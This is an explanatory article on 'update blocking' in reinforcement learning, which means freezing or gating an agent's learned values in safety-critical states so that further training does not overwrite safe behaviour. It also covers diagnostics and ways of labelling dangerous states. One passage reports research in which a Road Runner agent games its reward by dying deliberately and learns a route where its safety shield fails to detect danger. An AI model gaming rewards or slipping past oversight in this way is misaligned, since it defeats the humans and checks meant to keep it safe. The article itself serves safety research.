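# Update blocking in reinforcement learning: keeping learned safe behaviour from being overwritten, and what it does to exploration

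## How an agent learns safe behaviour and how further learning can overwrite it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Throughout training, every new experience adjusts what the agent has already learned. These adjustments make the agent better at its task, but they can also undo what it has learned about keeping away from a danger.

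Update blocking means preventing or restricting changes to what an agent has learned in designated safety-critical states, where at least one available action is unsafe. No established algorithm has this name. Few experiments have directly tested freezing an agent's estimates in chosen states, so most of the evidence comes from related methods that constrain a neural network or filter the agent's actions.

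### States, actions and values

A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number, and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1.

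Many agents choose actions using Q-values. A Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will receive if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The agent can then make the greedy choice, which is the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a junction, B, where two roads lead to its destination. The detour reliably gives a reward of 8. The shortcut gives 10 nine times in ten, but otherwise the robot has an accident and receives −100. The shortcut's average reward is therefore 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. The correct Q-values at B are 8 for the detour and −1 for the shortcut, and a robot that has learned them takes the detour.

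*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) gives definitions that fit this case. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step, which makes the shortcut unsafe and B a safety-critical state. A policy is safe if its greedy choice in every safety-critical state is a safe action. Safety at B therefore depends only on which of two estimates is higher. The shortcut's estimate can be several points too high without changing what the greedy robot does, as long as it doesn't pass 8.

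### The update rule

Q-learning is a standard method for learning such values. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′, and then changes one Q-value:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The first two terms in the brackets form the target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action a′ in the new state. The error is the target minus the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the update removes. The agent learns nothing if α is 0, and the target completely replaces the old estimate if α is 1.

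Part of the target is an estimate, because the agent does not know the next state's true value and uses its current Q-value instead. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn after every step without waiting for the trip to end, but it also passes errors back to earlier states. For example, if the best estimate at B is 8, driving to B earns no reward and γ = 0.9, the target one step before B is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the estimate at B wrongly rises to 8.625, this target rises to about 7.76.

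Both roads out of B end the trip. There is no next state to value, so at B the target is just the reward.

### Three lucky crossings

A purely greedy robot with the right Q-values would never take the shortcut, so it would never update the shortcut's Q-value. But an agent that is still learning has to explore, because an action may look poor only because the agent hasn't tried it enough. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest Q-value. With ε = 0.1 and two roads, the robot takes the shortcut on one visit in twenty, on average. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that this kind of exploration does nothing to avoid dangerous situations.

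With α = 0.5, the shortcut's estimate moves halfway to each new reward. Starting from the correct value of −1, three crossings without an accident, followed by one with, do this:

| Crossing of the shortcut | Reward | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Second | 10 | 4.5 | 7.25 |
| Third | 10 | 7.25 | 8.625 |
| An accident | −100 | 8.625 | −45.69 |

After the third crossing, the shortcut's estimated value exceeds the detour's 8, so the greedy choice at B is now the shortcut, even though it is as dangerous as before. The chance that three crossings in a row go well is 0.9³ = 0.729, so a robot that begins with perfect estimates is more likely than not to lose its safe behaviour by the third time it explores the shortcut. At one exploratory crossing in twenty visits, three crossings take about sixty visits on average.

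The rule corrects the mistake, but only after an accident. Until then, each lucky trip pushes the estimate closer to 10 and the robot stays on the shortcut. The accident comes on average at the tenth crossing after the switch. It drops the estimate to about −46, which makes the detour the greedy choice again. This correction does not last either, because five more lucky exploratory crossings bring the estimate back above 8. Even from −100, the lowest the estimate can go, six are enough. A robot that keeps exploring with this learning rate will therefore keep switching between the two roads.

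A smaller learning rate makes the estimate harder to overwrite. With α = 0.1, the climb from −1 past 8 takes seventeen lucky crossings in a row, which happens with a probability of about 0.17. If α shrinks towards zero on a suitable schedule, and the robot keeps sampling the road, the estimate settles at −1. But shrinking α also makes the robot slow to adjust when a road really has changed, so designers often keep α constant. Freezing an estimate amounts to setting α to zero for one action in one state and leaving it unchanged everywhere else.

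### Tables, networks and the replay buffer

So far the robot has kept its Q-values in a table, with one entry for each pair of state and action. An update changes a single entry. Tables become impractical once there are too many states to list, as with camera images, and then designers use a neural network: a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, that takes in a state and puts out a Q-value for each action. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, write the update for a network as

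θ ← θ + α(y − Q(s,a;θ))∇Q(s,a;θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, y is the same target as before, and the gradient ∇Q gives the direction in which changing each parameter would raise the estimate. The same parameters serve every state. An update after a trip on the far side of town can therefore shift the Q-values at B, although the robot has not been near B.

Networks usually learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences that the training program samples at random. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained their agents for ten million frames with a buffer that held only the latest million. They lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, so the most random play had left the buffer by frame two million. In a dangerous task, that play would probably contain most of the accidents. Mnih and colleagues noted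 that the buffer does not distinguish important experiences from others.

Lipton and colleagues point out that once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it make up an ever smaller share of the training data, and the network can gradually return to assigning high values to the actions that lead to it. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning as it trains on new data that no longer contains the old cases. They argue that a larger penalty does not solve the problem, because its effect fades once the buffer no longer holds the trajectories that incurred it. By contrast, an agent that uses a table instead of a network "never forgets the learned dynamics of its environment".

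A table does not forget through disuse, but its estimate at B still went wrong because the robot visited the shortcut and those visits happened to be misleading. A network can lose its estimate through either a lucky run at B or a long absence from B. A block that stops only the first kind of loss does not prevent the second.

### Four things to hold fixed

The most direct form of update blocking works on the table entry. The designer marks the shortcut at B and skips its update, which makes the entry a frozen value. The robot still uses the −1 when it compares the two roads, but crossings no longer change it, so three lucky trips don't alter the greedy choice. A gate is a more flexible rule that determines whether, in which direction or by how much an update can change the estimate. A gate at B might let the shortcut's value fall after an accident but never rise.

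A designer can also block the training sample by discarding the record of a crossing before the agent learns from it. In a table, this has the same result, because an entry that receives no samples doesn't change. In a network, however, the shortcut's Q-value depends on parameters that keep changing with every sample from elsewhere. Discarding the samples from B can therefore cause the forgetting it was meant to prevent, because it removes the examples that would have kept the estimate from drifting.

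Freezing the network's parameters prevents overwriting directly, but the parameters that affect behaviour at B also affect behaviour in other states, so a complete freeze would stop all learning. Practical methods therefore allow some change. Some penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old behaviour. Anisimov and colleagues instead compute a region of parameter values within which every policy passes their safety test on the original task, and after each update they move any parameter outside it back to the edge.

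The last option is to leave learning alone and control the agent's actions. A shield is a component outside the learner that replaces or forbids unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place it either before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it corrects only unsafe choices. They compute the shield in advance from a formal safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes a shield that its designers keep revising as new data comes in. It too changes an action only when necessary, and with Q-learning the substitute is the permitted action with the highest Q-value. Amodei and colleagues describe a cruder version, in which a hard-coded manoeuvre overrides a robot helicopter's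 policy whenever the helicopter flies too close to the ground. They write that such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance.

A shield at B that permits only the detour keeps the robot off the shortcut whatever its Q-values are. Anisimov and colleagues object that shielding may hide the loss of safe behaviour without preventing it. If the Q-values are stored in a table, the shield also stops the robot from sampling the shortcut, so an estimate of −1 stays at −1. If they come from a network, the estimate can drift to 9 without changing what the robot does while shielded, and the robot will take the shortcut as soon as it runs without the shield.

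None of these approaches has solved the problem. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared both kinds of method and found that current safe-learning methods still tend to forget heavily, while methods designed to prevent forgetting often compromise safety when they include no safety measures.

### Does blocking keep the agent safe, or keep it wrong?

A block preserves the current estimate, whether or not it is accurate. Blocking updates to the shortcut's value at −1 prevents the lucky run from doing harm. But if the block comes three crossings later, when the value is 8.625, the robot will always prefer the dangerous road, because an accident can no longer lower the estimate.

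The stored number may not reflect any experience. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026), agents learned to cross FrozenLake, a grid of sixteen squares with holes in the ice, without ever entering an unsafe state, so the Q-values of the unsafe actions stayed at their starting value of zero. At B, a zero would be harmless because the detour's value of 8 is higher. But in a task where every safe route has a negative value and the best is −5, the untouched zero would be the highest value, and freezing it would make the untried, unsafe action the permanent greedy choice.

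An estimate that was right when it was frozen can also become wrong if the environment changes. Suppose a road crew repairs the shortcut, so that it now gives a reward of 10 every time. The robot's exploratory crossings all go well, but the frozen entry stays at −1, and each trip by the detour earns 2 less than the shortcut would. That is a small loss in exchange for safety, but the robot can't tell three good crossings of a repaired road from three lucky crossings of a dangerous one, so a block that ignores the lucky crossings must also ignore the good ones. A change to the detour can do more harm. If a rockfall makes the detour deadly and the designer has frozen both entries, the robot will keep taking it, because no accident can lower its frozen value of 8.

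## Confirming that training is erasing safe behaviour

Update blocking is worth using only if continued learning makes the agent unsafe. An unsafe action alone does not show this, because the agent may have been exploring, its reward may favour the unsafe action, or it may never have learned about the danger. Freezing its Q-values would not fix any of these problems.

### Other causes of unsafe actions

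Random exploration sometimes sends the delivery robot down the shortcut even if its Q-values are perfect. In that case, training has not erased the safe behaviour, and the remedy is to change how the robot explores.

A badly chosen reward is harder to recognise, because it can produce a record of accidents that looks like forgetting. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained agents on Road Runner, an Atari game in which a bird flees a coyote, and counted every death on the first level as a catastrophe. Agents in this game learn to die on purpose, because a well-timed death makes them repeat part of level 1, where they earn more points than on level 2. With a shield added, deaths stayed rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no shield. Videos showed that the agent had learned a new way to die,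 by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where the shield failed to detect the danger, and waiting for the coyote. Reward fell during a few earlier spikes in the death rate, whereas these deliberate deaths earned extra points, and freezing the policy at this stage would have kept the agent dying on purpose.

Some agents were never safe. Saunders and colleagues trained agents without oversight in three games, and the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each. In Pong, the reward gave them no reason to avoid the part of the screen that the researchers had declared off limits. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, the reward did give them a reason to avoid catastrophes, but they never played well enough to learn to do so.

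Showing that an agent has forgotten safe behaviour requires comparing an earlier copy of it with a later one. The earlier copy must act safely in a given state, and the later one must act unsafely in the same state, under the same conditions and for the same reward. Running both copies in the current environment also rules out a change in the environment, rather than in the agent, as the cause.

### Falling off the same hill

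*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), the first version of their paper on intrinsic fear, demonstrated this kind of loss in small games. One of them, Adventure Seeker, is simple enough to solve by hand. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise. The reward equals the player's position, so it is larger higher up the hill. A player who goes past either end falls off, and the episode ends. The best policy is to walk right until some threshold and turn back above it.

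The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network and learns from a replay buffer. It quickly found a nearly optimal threshold. As training continued, it alternated between that policy and one that moved right from every position. The agent starts between 0.25 and 0.75, so if it always moves right, it falls off after 25 to 75 moves on average. Over several runs, the number of falls per move settled at a level that more training did not reduce.

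The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A DQN typically dropped the pole or ran off the screen 4,000 to 5,000 times. With a second network that predicted danger and lowered the learning target accordingly, some agents failed only a few hundred times in millions of moves.

Lipton and colleagues attribute the relapse to the shrinking share of accidents in the training data. A bigger buffer slows this but doesn't stop it. Suppose an agent has 1,000 accidents in its first million moves and none afterwards. A buffer that keeps everything still has all 1,000 at move ten million, but they make up only one sample in 10,000. If each update uses 32 samples, only about one update in 310 includes an accident, and the rest adjust the same parameters to fit other data.

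Raising the penalty from −100 to −10,000 doesn't change that, because it makes those rare updates larger but doesn't affect the updates between them.

An obvious response is to store bad experiences separately, but the early evidence for this is mixed. Lipton and colleagues tried sampling failures more often and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN. *Laboratory Experiments of Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Optics Control* (2024), however, describes a controller that permanently keeps 10,000 frames of deliberately noisy early data as examples of bad actions. Without these frames, the controller eventually loses what it had learned about those actions and starts trying them again.

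### Turning learning off

A steady rate of accidents could still come from random action choices rather than from training erasing safe behaviour. Saunders and colleagues separated the two explanations in Pong, where they counted it as a catastrophe if the agent's paddle went near the bottom of the screen. A human watched a new agent for about four hours, blocked every move into that zone and penalised the agent for trying. A classifier then learned to imitate the human and took over permanently. It stopped every catastrophe, but the agent kept attempting them about once in 100,000 frames.

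The agent used A3C, a method in which a network gives each action a probability. Normally the agent draws its action at random according to those probabilities, which makes its policy stochastic. The researchers compared this with a deterministic version that always takes the most probable action. They ran each version with its usual learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and with a learning rate of zero:

| Policy | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
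|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 10⁻⁴ | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Deterministic | 10⁻⁴ | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Stochastic | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Deterministic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making the policy deterministic raised the rate of attempts from about one in 83 episodes to one in 13, when it should have lowered the rate if random choices were the main cause. Turning off learning reduced the attempts under both policies. Within each pair of runs, the only difference was whether new experience could change the network, so the attempts that disappeared must have come from learning. With learning off, the deterministic policy made no attempts, so the remaining rate of 0.003 under the stochastic policy came from random choices.

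The deterministic pair is the stronger evidence because its difference is more than four times the standard error, compared with a little over two times for the stochastic pair. Saunders and colleagues don't explain why the deterministic agent did worse while it was learning. One likely reason is that a stochastic agent samples the unsafe action while its probability is still low, and the penalty pushes that probability back down. A deterministic agent isn't penalised until the unsafe action has become its first choice.

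The experiment also helps show how the agent lost its safe behaviour. Lucky crossings raised the value of the shortcut for the delivery robot, but this agent was penalised on every attempt, so it had no lucky ones to learn from. The loss most likely came from training on other situations, as Lipton and colleagues had argued. The penalty wasn't too small either. In a related run without the shield, the researchers set it 46 points above the best score the agents achieved in Pong, so no later gain could make up for it, yet catastrophes became rare without ever stopping.

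Setting the learning rate to zero is the most extreme form of update blocking. It freezes every parameter instead of a single table entry, which prevents all forgetting and all improvement. If a copy of the agent chooses the unsafe action at B with learning off, freezing only its behaviour at B will not make it safe there either.

### One snapshot is not enough

A run with learning off tests the agent as it was at one moment. After the Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3, so the agent could look perfectly safe or reckless depending on when the snapshot was taken.

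Changes this fast are common in value-based agents too. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the greedy action changes in DQN-style agents playing Atari games. A single update changed it in roughly 10% of states, and still in about 5% late in training, when performance had stopped improving. At 10% per update, the greedy action in an average state would change a million times over ten million updates. The greedy action changes even in states that were not part of the update, as *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes.

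Most of these changes are probably harmless, and Schaul and colleagues did not count how many led to dangerous actions. But they found that agents often explore well enough with ε = 0, because the greedy policy itself keeps changing. Setting ε to zero to test whether the agent is still unsafe without exploration therefore works only if learning is also turned off.

They also found fewer changes where the best action was further ahead of the runner-up. The gap between the best safe and best unsafe Q-values is worth recording because it can shrink for a long time before the greedy choice changes. At B, the gap starts at 8 − (−1) = 9.

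### Losing skills in places the agent no longer visits

In Lipton's account, an agent stops encountering danger because it has become good at avoiding it. An agent can also stop visiting part of its environment because it is still learning in another part. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into close states, which the agent meets from the start, and far states, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones. A state coverage gap exists when the agent begins fine-tuning skilled in the far states but not in the close ones. Its skill in the far states then deteriorates while it learns the close ones.

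In one experiment, a robot arm had to hammer a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. It had already learned the last two tasks. After 100,000 steps of further training, its success rate at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero. The network still gave a high probability to some of the correct actions, so a partial loss of the behaviour was enough to make the whole task fail.

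The researchers found the same pattern in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player moves through a series of rooms. They trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then trained it from the start of the game. During this second stage, they also tested it separately in Room 7, and its success rate there fell considerably before its training brought it back to the room. It returned after about 20 million steps and began to improve, but it did not regain its original success rate.

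A small model from the same paper shows how this interference works. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. Its observation o is −c on the way out and c on the way back, for a constant c. It moves right with probability σ(wo + b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and w and b are the only parameters. The agent has already learned to walk home and now has to learn to walk out to the apple.

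An update that makes the agent more likely to move right on the way out changes w by −kc and b by k, where k is the size of the step. This raises wo + b by k(1 + c²) on the way out, but also by k(1 − c²) on the way home, where the agent should move left. The unwanted change is 98% as large as the intended one when c = 0.1, and zero when c = 1. When two situations give the network similar inputs, an update made in one changes the network's output in the other by almost as much, even if they call for opposite actions. Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when c was small, and also when the apple was further away, because the agent then took longer to reach the return journey and correct the damage.

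These experiments measured task success, not safety. Still, a safety-critical state that the agent rarely visits is a far state in this sense, and the update rule is the same for safe behaviour as for any other skill.

### Safety costs that jump when the task changes

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) studies safety directly. Coursey and colleagues trained a robot arm to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then to do all three again, with two million steps on each task. Throughout, a coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step was always the angle at which the mug was tilted.

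One of the methods they tested was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which seeks reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit. CPO's safety costs jumped when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and jumped again when the button task returned. The second jump is much better evidence of forgetting, because the arm had already practised the button task for two million steps before spending four million on the other tasks. The first could mean only that the arm had not yet learned to avoid the mug while reaching for a button. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraints when the reward changes.

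They show these jumps in graphs, averaged over several runs, but don't quantify them. Their measure of forgetting tracks lost reward or task success, so it doesn't measure how much safe behaviour the arm lost. Running the copy saved at the end of the first button task, with learning off, would provide the missing comparison.

A low safety cost doesn't by itself show that an agent remembers how to be safe, because the agent may just be failing to do its task. In their experiments, a method that combined a safety penalty with protection for important parameters avoided the jumps, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, against 85% for CPO. An arm that barely attempts its task has few chances to knock over a mug. Similarly, in a test where a simulated cheetah had to run without breaking a speed limit, an agent that learned from stored experience had less than a tenth of the safety costs of a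 standard agent, largely because it had never learned to run fast.

Anisimov and colleagues also report that unconstrained training on a new task can erase safe behaviour on an old one. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) find that language models can forget earlier learning even when the set of training problems stays the same.

### A diagnostic procedure

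No standard test exists for the loss of safe behaviour, but these experiments supply the parts of one.

1. Choose a fixed set of test states. Include dangerous states that the agent no longer visits, and write down which actions are unsafe in each. Save copies of the agent at regular intervals and test them all on the same set. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) did something similar in an obstacle course, where the agent always trained from one corner but every 20 epochs had to start from a slightly different square. Keep the test data out of the replay buffer, or the test itself will remind the agent of the danger.

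2. Run several saved copies with the learning rate at zero and exploration at its usual setting. Compare each with a run that starts from the same copy and continues learning. If unsafe attempts are more frequent only when learning is on, learning is the likely cause.

3. Repeat the comparison with greedy action choices. For an agent with Q-values, part of this step needs no driving at all: compute the Q-values in each test state and check whether the highest belongs to a safe action. This carries no risk of an accident. Record the gap between the best safe and best unsafe values too.

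4. Count unsafe attempts separately from unsafe outcomes, and divide them by the number of visits to the state. The Pong agent caused no catastrophes behind its shield, but it was still attempting them. At B, nine out of ten trips along the shortcut end without an accident, so a count of accidents misses most of the unsafe choices.

Finding no unsafe attempts is weak evidence of safety unless the test runs for enough episodes. The stochastic Pong agent made 0.003 unsafe attempts per episode with learning off. At that rate, it takes about 1,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of observing at least one.

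Averages can also hide a loss. Suppose an agent's rate of safe choices rises from 80% to 90% in nine test states but falls from 100% to 20% in the tenth. The average rises from 82% to 83%. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring what they call unrecovered loss, which is the best score so far minus the current score, calculated for each test item before averaging. In the tenth state it would be 80 percentage points. The best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so researchers should retest the copy of the agent that achieved it before treating the difference as forgetting.

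Together, the runs point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause | Would blocking updates help? |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy's greedy choice is safe, and unsafe attempts occur only with exploration on | Random exploration | No |
| No copy is safe | The agent never learned, or the reward favours the unsafe action | No |
| An earlier copy is safe and a later one is not, and reward rose as safety fell | The agent may have found a way to profit from the unsafe action | Only as a stopgap while the designer corrects the reward |
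| An earlier copy is safe and a later one is not, with no gain in reward | Learning has erased safe behaviour | Yes, using the earlier copy |
| An earlier copy was safe when saved but has accidents in today's environment | The environment has changed | No, it would preserve an outdated policy |

A temporary rise in reward doesn't rule out forgetting, because a run of lucky crossings at B also raises the robot's reward until an accident happens. If the record of visits shows that the robot used the shortcut several times without an accident just before its greedy choice changed, those crossings probably misled it, and blocking updates from them would have prevented the change. If the robot had not been near B for a long time, training elsewhere must have shifted the estimate, and blocking updates from B would have made no difference.

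## Choosing which states to protect and when to freeze them

Once tests with learning turned off show that training is erasing safe behaviour, the designer has to decide which states to protect and when to freeze them. B is easy to pick out because it is the only dangerous place on the robot's route and its accident rate is known. Most tasks don't come with a list of dangerous states, so the designer has to identify them by writing a rule, working backwards from known catastrophes, or training a classifier on a person's decisions to intervene.

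### Writing a rule

Anisimov and colleagues turn their definition of an unsafe action into a rule, which they call an unsafety labelling function:

U(s,a) = 1 if P(the next state is unsafe | s,a) > 0, and 0 otherwise

A program applies the function to every pair of state and action to list the safety-critical states. The function can be very short. On a frozen lake, it labels moving towards an adjacent hole as unsafe. The designer needs to know which moves to forbid, but not how the rest of the environment works. Anisimov and colleagues use these labels to compute their certified region of network parameters. Their method needs a list of every safety-critical state, so it only works if the number of states is finite.

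"Any chance" is a strict standard because it rules out the shortcut whether accidents happen on one trip in ten or one in a million. If the detour also carries a one-in-a-million risk, B has no safe action, and the method assumes that such states don't occur. The designer then has to set a limit on the probability of an accident instead. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) takes this approach with patients, for whom few treatments are free of risk. It estimates how likely each treatment is to lead to a dead end, a state from which a bad outcome is unavoidable.

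The rule also looks only one step ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) describe a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can't stop in time, even if it brakes at once. They call such a state irrecoverable because, although it is not itself a violation, every sequence of actions leads to one. If the designer counts only collisions as unsafe, the rule marks the moment before impact, when braking and accelerating both score 1 and there is no safe behaviour left to freeze. If the designer also counts irrecoverable states as unsafe, the rule marks the earlier moment when braking can still prevent the collision but accelerating would make it unavoidable.

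Those states are hard to find. Engineers can usually say what counts as a violation, but, as Thomas and colleagues note, knowing which states are irrecoverable requires knowing how the system moves. Anisimov and colleagues leave rules that look several steps ahead for future work and suggest deriving them from a shield.

### Working back from a catastrophe

Lipton and colleagues' method only requires recognising a catastrophe after it has happened. They define a danger state as one within a certain number of steps of a catastrophe, and call that number the fear radius. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, their program puts the states within the fear radius into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer to predict how likely a catastrophe is within the fear radius. Lipton and colleagues used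 this prediction to penalise the agent. A designer could instead block updates in every state where the prediction exceeds a threshold, but Lipton and colleagues did not test this.

The right radius depends on how quickly the agent can escape danger. In Adventure Seeker, the hill-walking game, a radius of 5 was enough, because a player near the edge can turn round. In Cart-Pole, with a short radius, some agents survived for millions of moves and others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger for exactly the five moves before each failure, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20.

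If the radius is too small, the frozen states are all ones where every action leads to failure, and the earlier state where the right action would have helped can still be overwritten. Thomas and colleagues assume that once a state is irrecoverable, a violation follows within some number of steps, H*. The last state where the right action would have helped can therefore be H* + 1 steps before the violation, so the radius should be at least that large. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes four seconds to stop. If it makes ten decisions a second, H* is about 40, and a radius of 5 covers only the last half second before the violation. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) relies on a similar assumption about driving.

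A very large radius includes harmless states in the danger zone. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, their penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε, where λ is the size of the penalty and ε is the probability that the best policy is in the danger zone. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so if the best policy spent 1% of its time in the zone, the guarantee would only limit the loss to 0.4 out of a possible 1. This weak guarantee doesn't cover freezing, because freezing, unlike the penalty, stops the agent from learning in the danger zone.

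The fear model has two other drawbacks. It learns only from catastrophes that have happened, and it scores states rather than actions, so at B it would signal danger without indicating which road to avoid.

### Learning from a person's interventions

Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate a person's interventions in Pong. It classifies each state and action as a pair. Its training data consisted of each state, the action the agent proposed and whether the person blocked that action.

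The method works best for catastrophes that the agent can still avoid at the last moment, because the person only has to recognise that one is imminent. Losing a point in Pong is harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes of the easier kind.

They estimate the labour with a simple formula:

time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

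In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples. The person's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours.

After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the danger and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If labelling had started with that agent, at 0.8 seconds per label, it would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. This is about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour working days. A safer agent takes longer to label because the classifier still needs 120 examples of danger, and the person has to label many more safe observations to find each one. Even at a tenth of a second per label, the fastest that Saunders and colleagues think possible, the work would take two weeks without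 a break.

This is a problem for update blocking, because an agent worth protecting has usually stopped the dangerous behaviour. The designer can avoid most of the difficulty by labelling the behaviour of an early, unskilled version of the agent and reusing the classifier trained on those labels. In Pong, the classifier also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues applied it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. They also suggest using agents that look for catastrophes early in training, and calling the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region.

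However, an early agent doesn't visit every state that a later one will. In Road Runner, the agent reached situations unlike those in the classifier's training data, and the classifier failed. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained it. This reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight, but didn't eliminate them.

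Good results on stored data don't rule this out. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) notes that a classifier that detects a robot's success with 95% precision offline can still make many mistakes once the robot is learning. Its remedy is to retrain the classifier whenever someone corrects a label.

### Late and ambiguous labels

People sometimes intervene some time after the agent makes a mistake. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies agents that learn by imitating an expert who takes over when they make mistakes. Experts get distracted or wait to see whether the agent will recover, and they may wait longer as they come to trust it. If the expert grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, that moment is labelled as the mistake instead of the earlier moment when the car left the road.

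Labelling every state shortly before an intervention as dangerous is too crude. Zhu and colleagues got poor results when they marked all of the preceding 30 steps as bad, probably because those steps included safe states as well as unsafe ones. They did better when they asked the expert to grade each delay from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for an intervention that came too late. On a simulated motorway, an agent trained with these grades crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, against 85% for one that learned only from the expert's corrections. These agents did not use reinforcement learning, but the expert's labels would arrive just as late if they did.

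People also intervene for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm and tended to step in when it stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. *UniIntervene* (2026) replaces much of this supervision with a learned model, which also looks for stalled progress. Both kinds of intervention would be poor safety labels unless the supervisor recorded the reason for each one.

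An off-the-shelf model could remove the labour, but it may not detect danger. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined a safety score based on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. In a simulated car race, the score mainly reflected whether the picture looked like a racing car on a track. It did fall for about twenty steps before a collision, but the fall was large when obstacles were far away and indistinguishable from zero when they were near. Reversing the meaning of the safe-driving captions made almost no difference.

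Fewer accidents don't prove that such labels are right, either. In *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), Tetteh and Fleming found that training with CLIP scores reduced the rate of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest of three driving settings but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest.

| Method | What the designer needs | What it marks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
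| Rule | A definition of unsafe moves | States and actions | Looks only one step ahead |
| Fear radius | Recorded catastrophes | States | Marks states too late if the radius is small |
| Intervention classifier | Hours or months of human attention | States and actions | Fails in unfamiliar situations |

### Missed states and false alarms

Each method misses some states that need protection, so the behaviour learned there can still be overwritten. It also marks some harmless states, which needlessly stops the agent from learning in them.

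Suppose a junction looks like B, but the designer isn't sure that its shortcut is dangerous. If it is, and training overwrites the safe choice, the robot earns −1 per trip instead of 8, a loss of 9. If the shortcut is harmless and worth 10, a robot whose preference for the detour is frozen earns 8 per trip instead of 10, a loss of 2. Freezing is then the better choice if the probability of danger is above 2/11, or about 18%. If an accident could injure someone, a much smaller probability would justify freezing.

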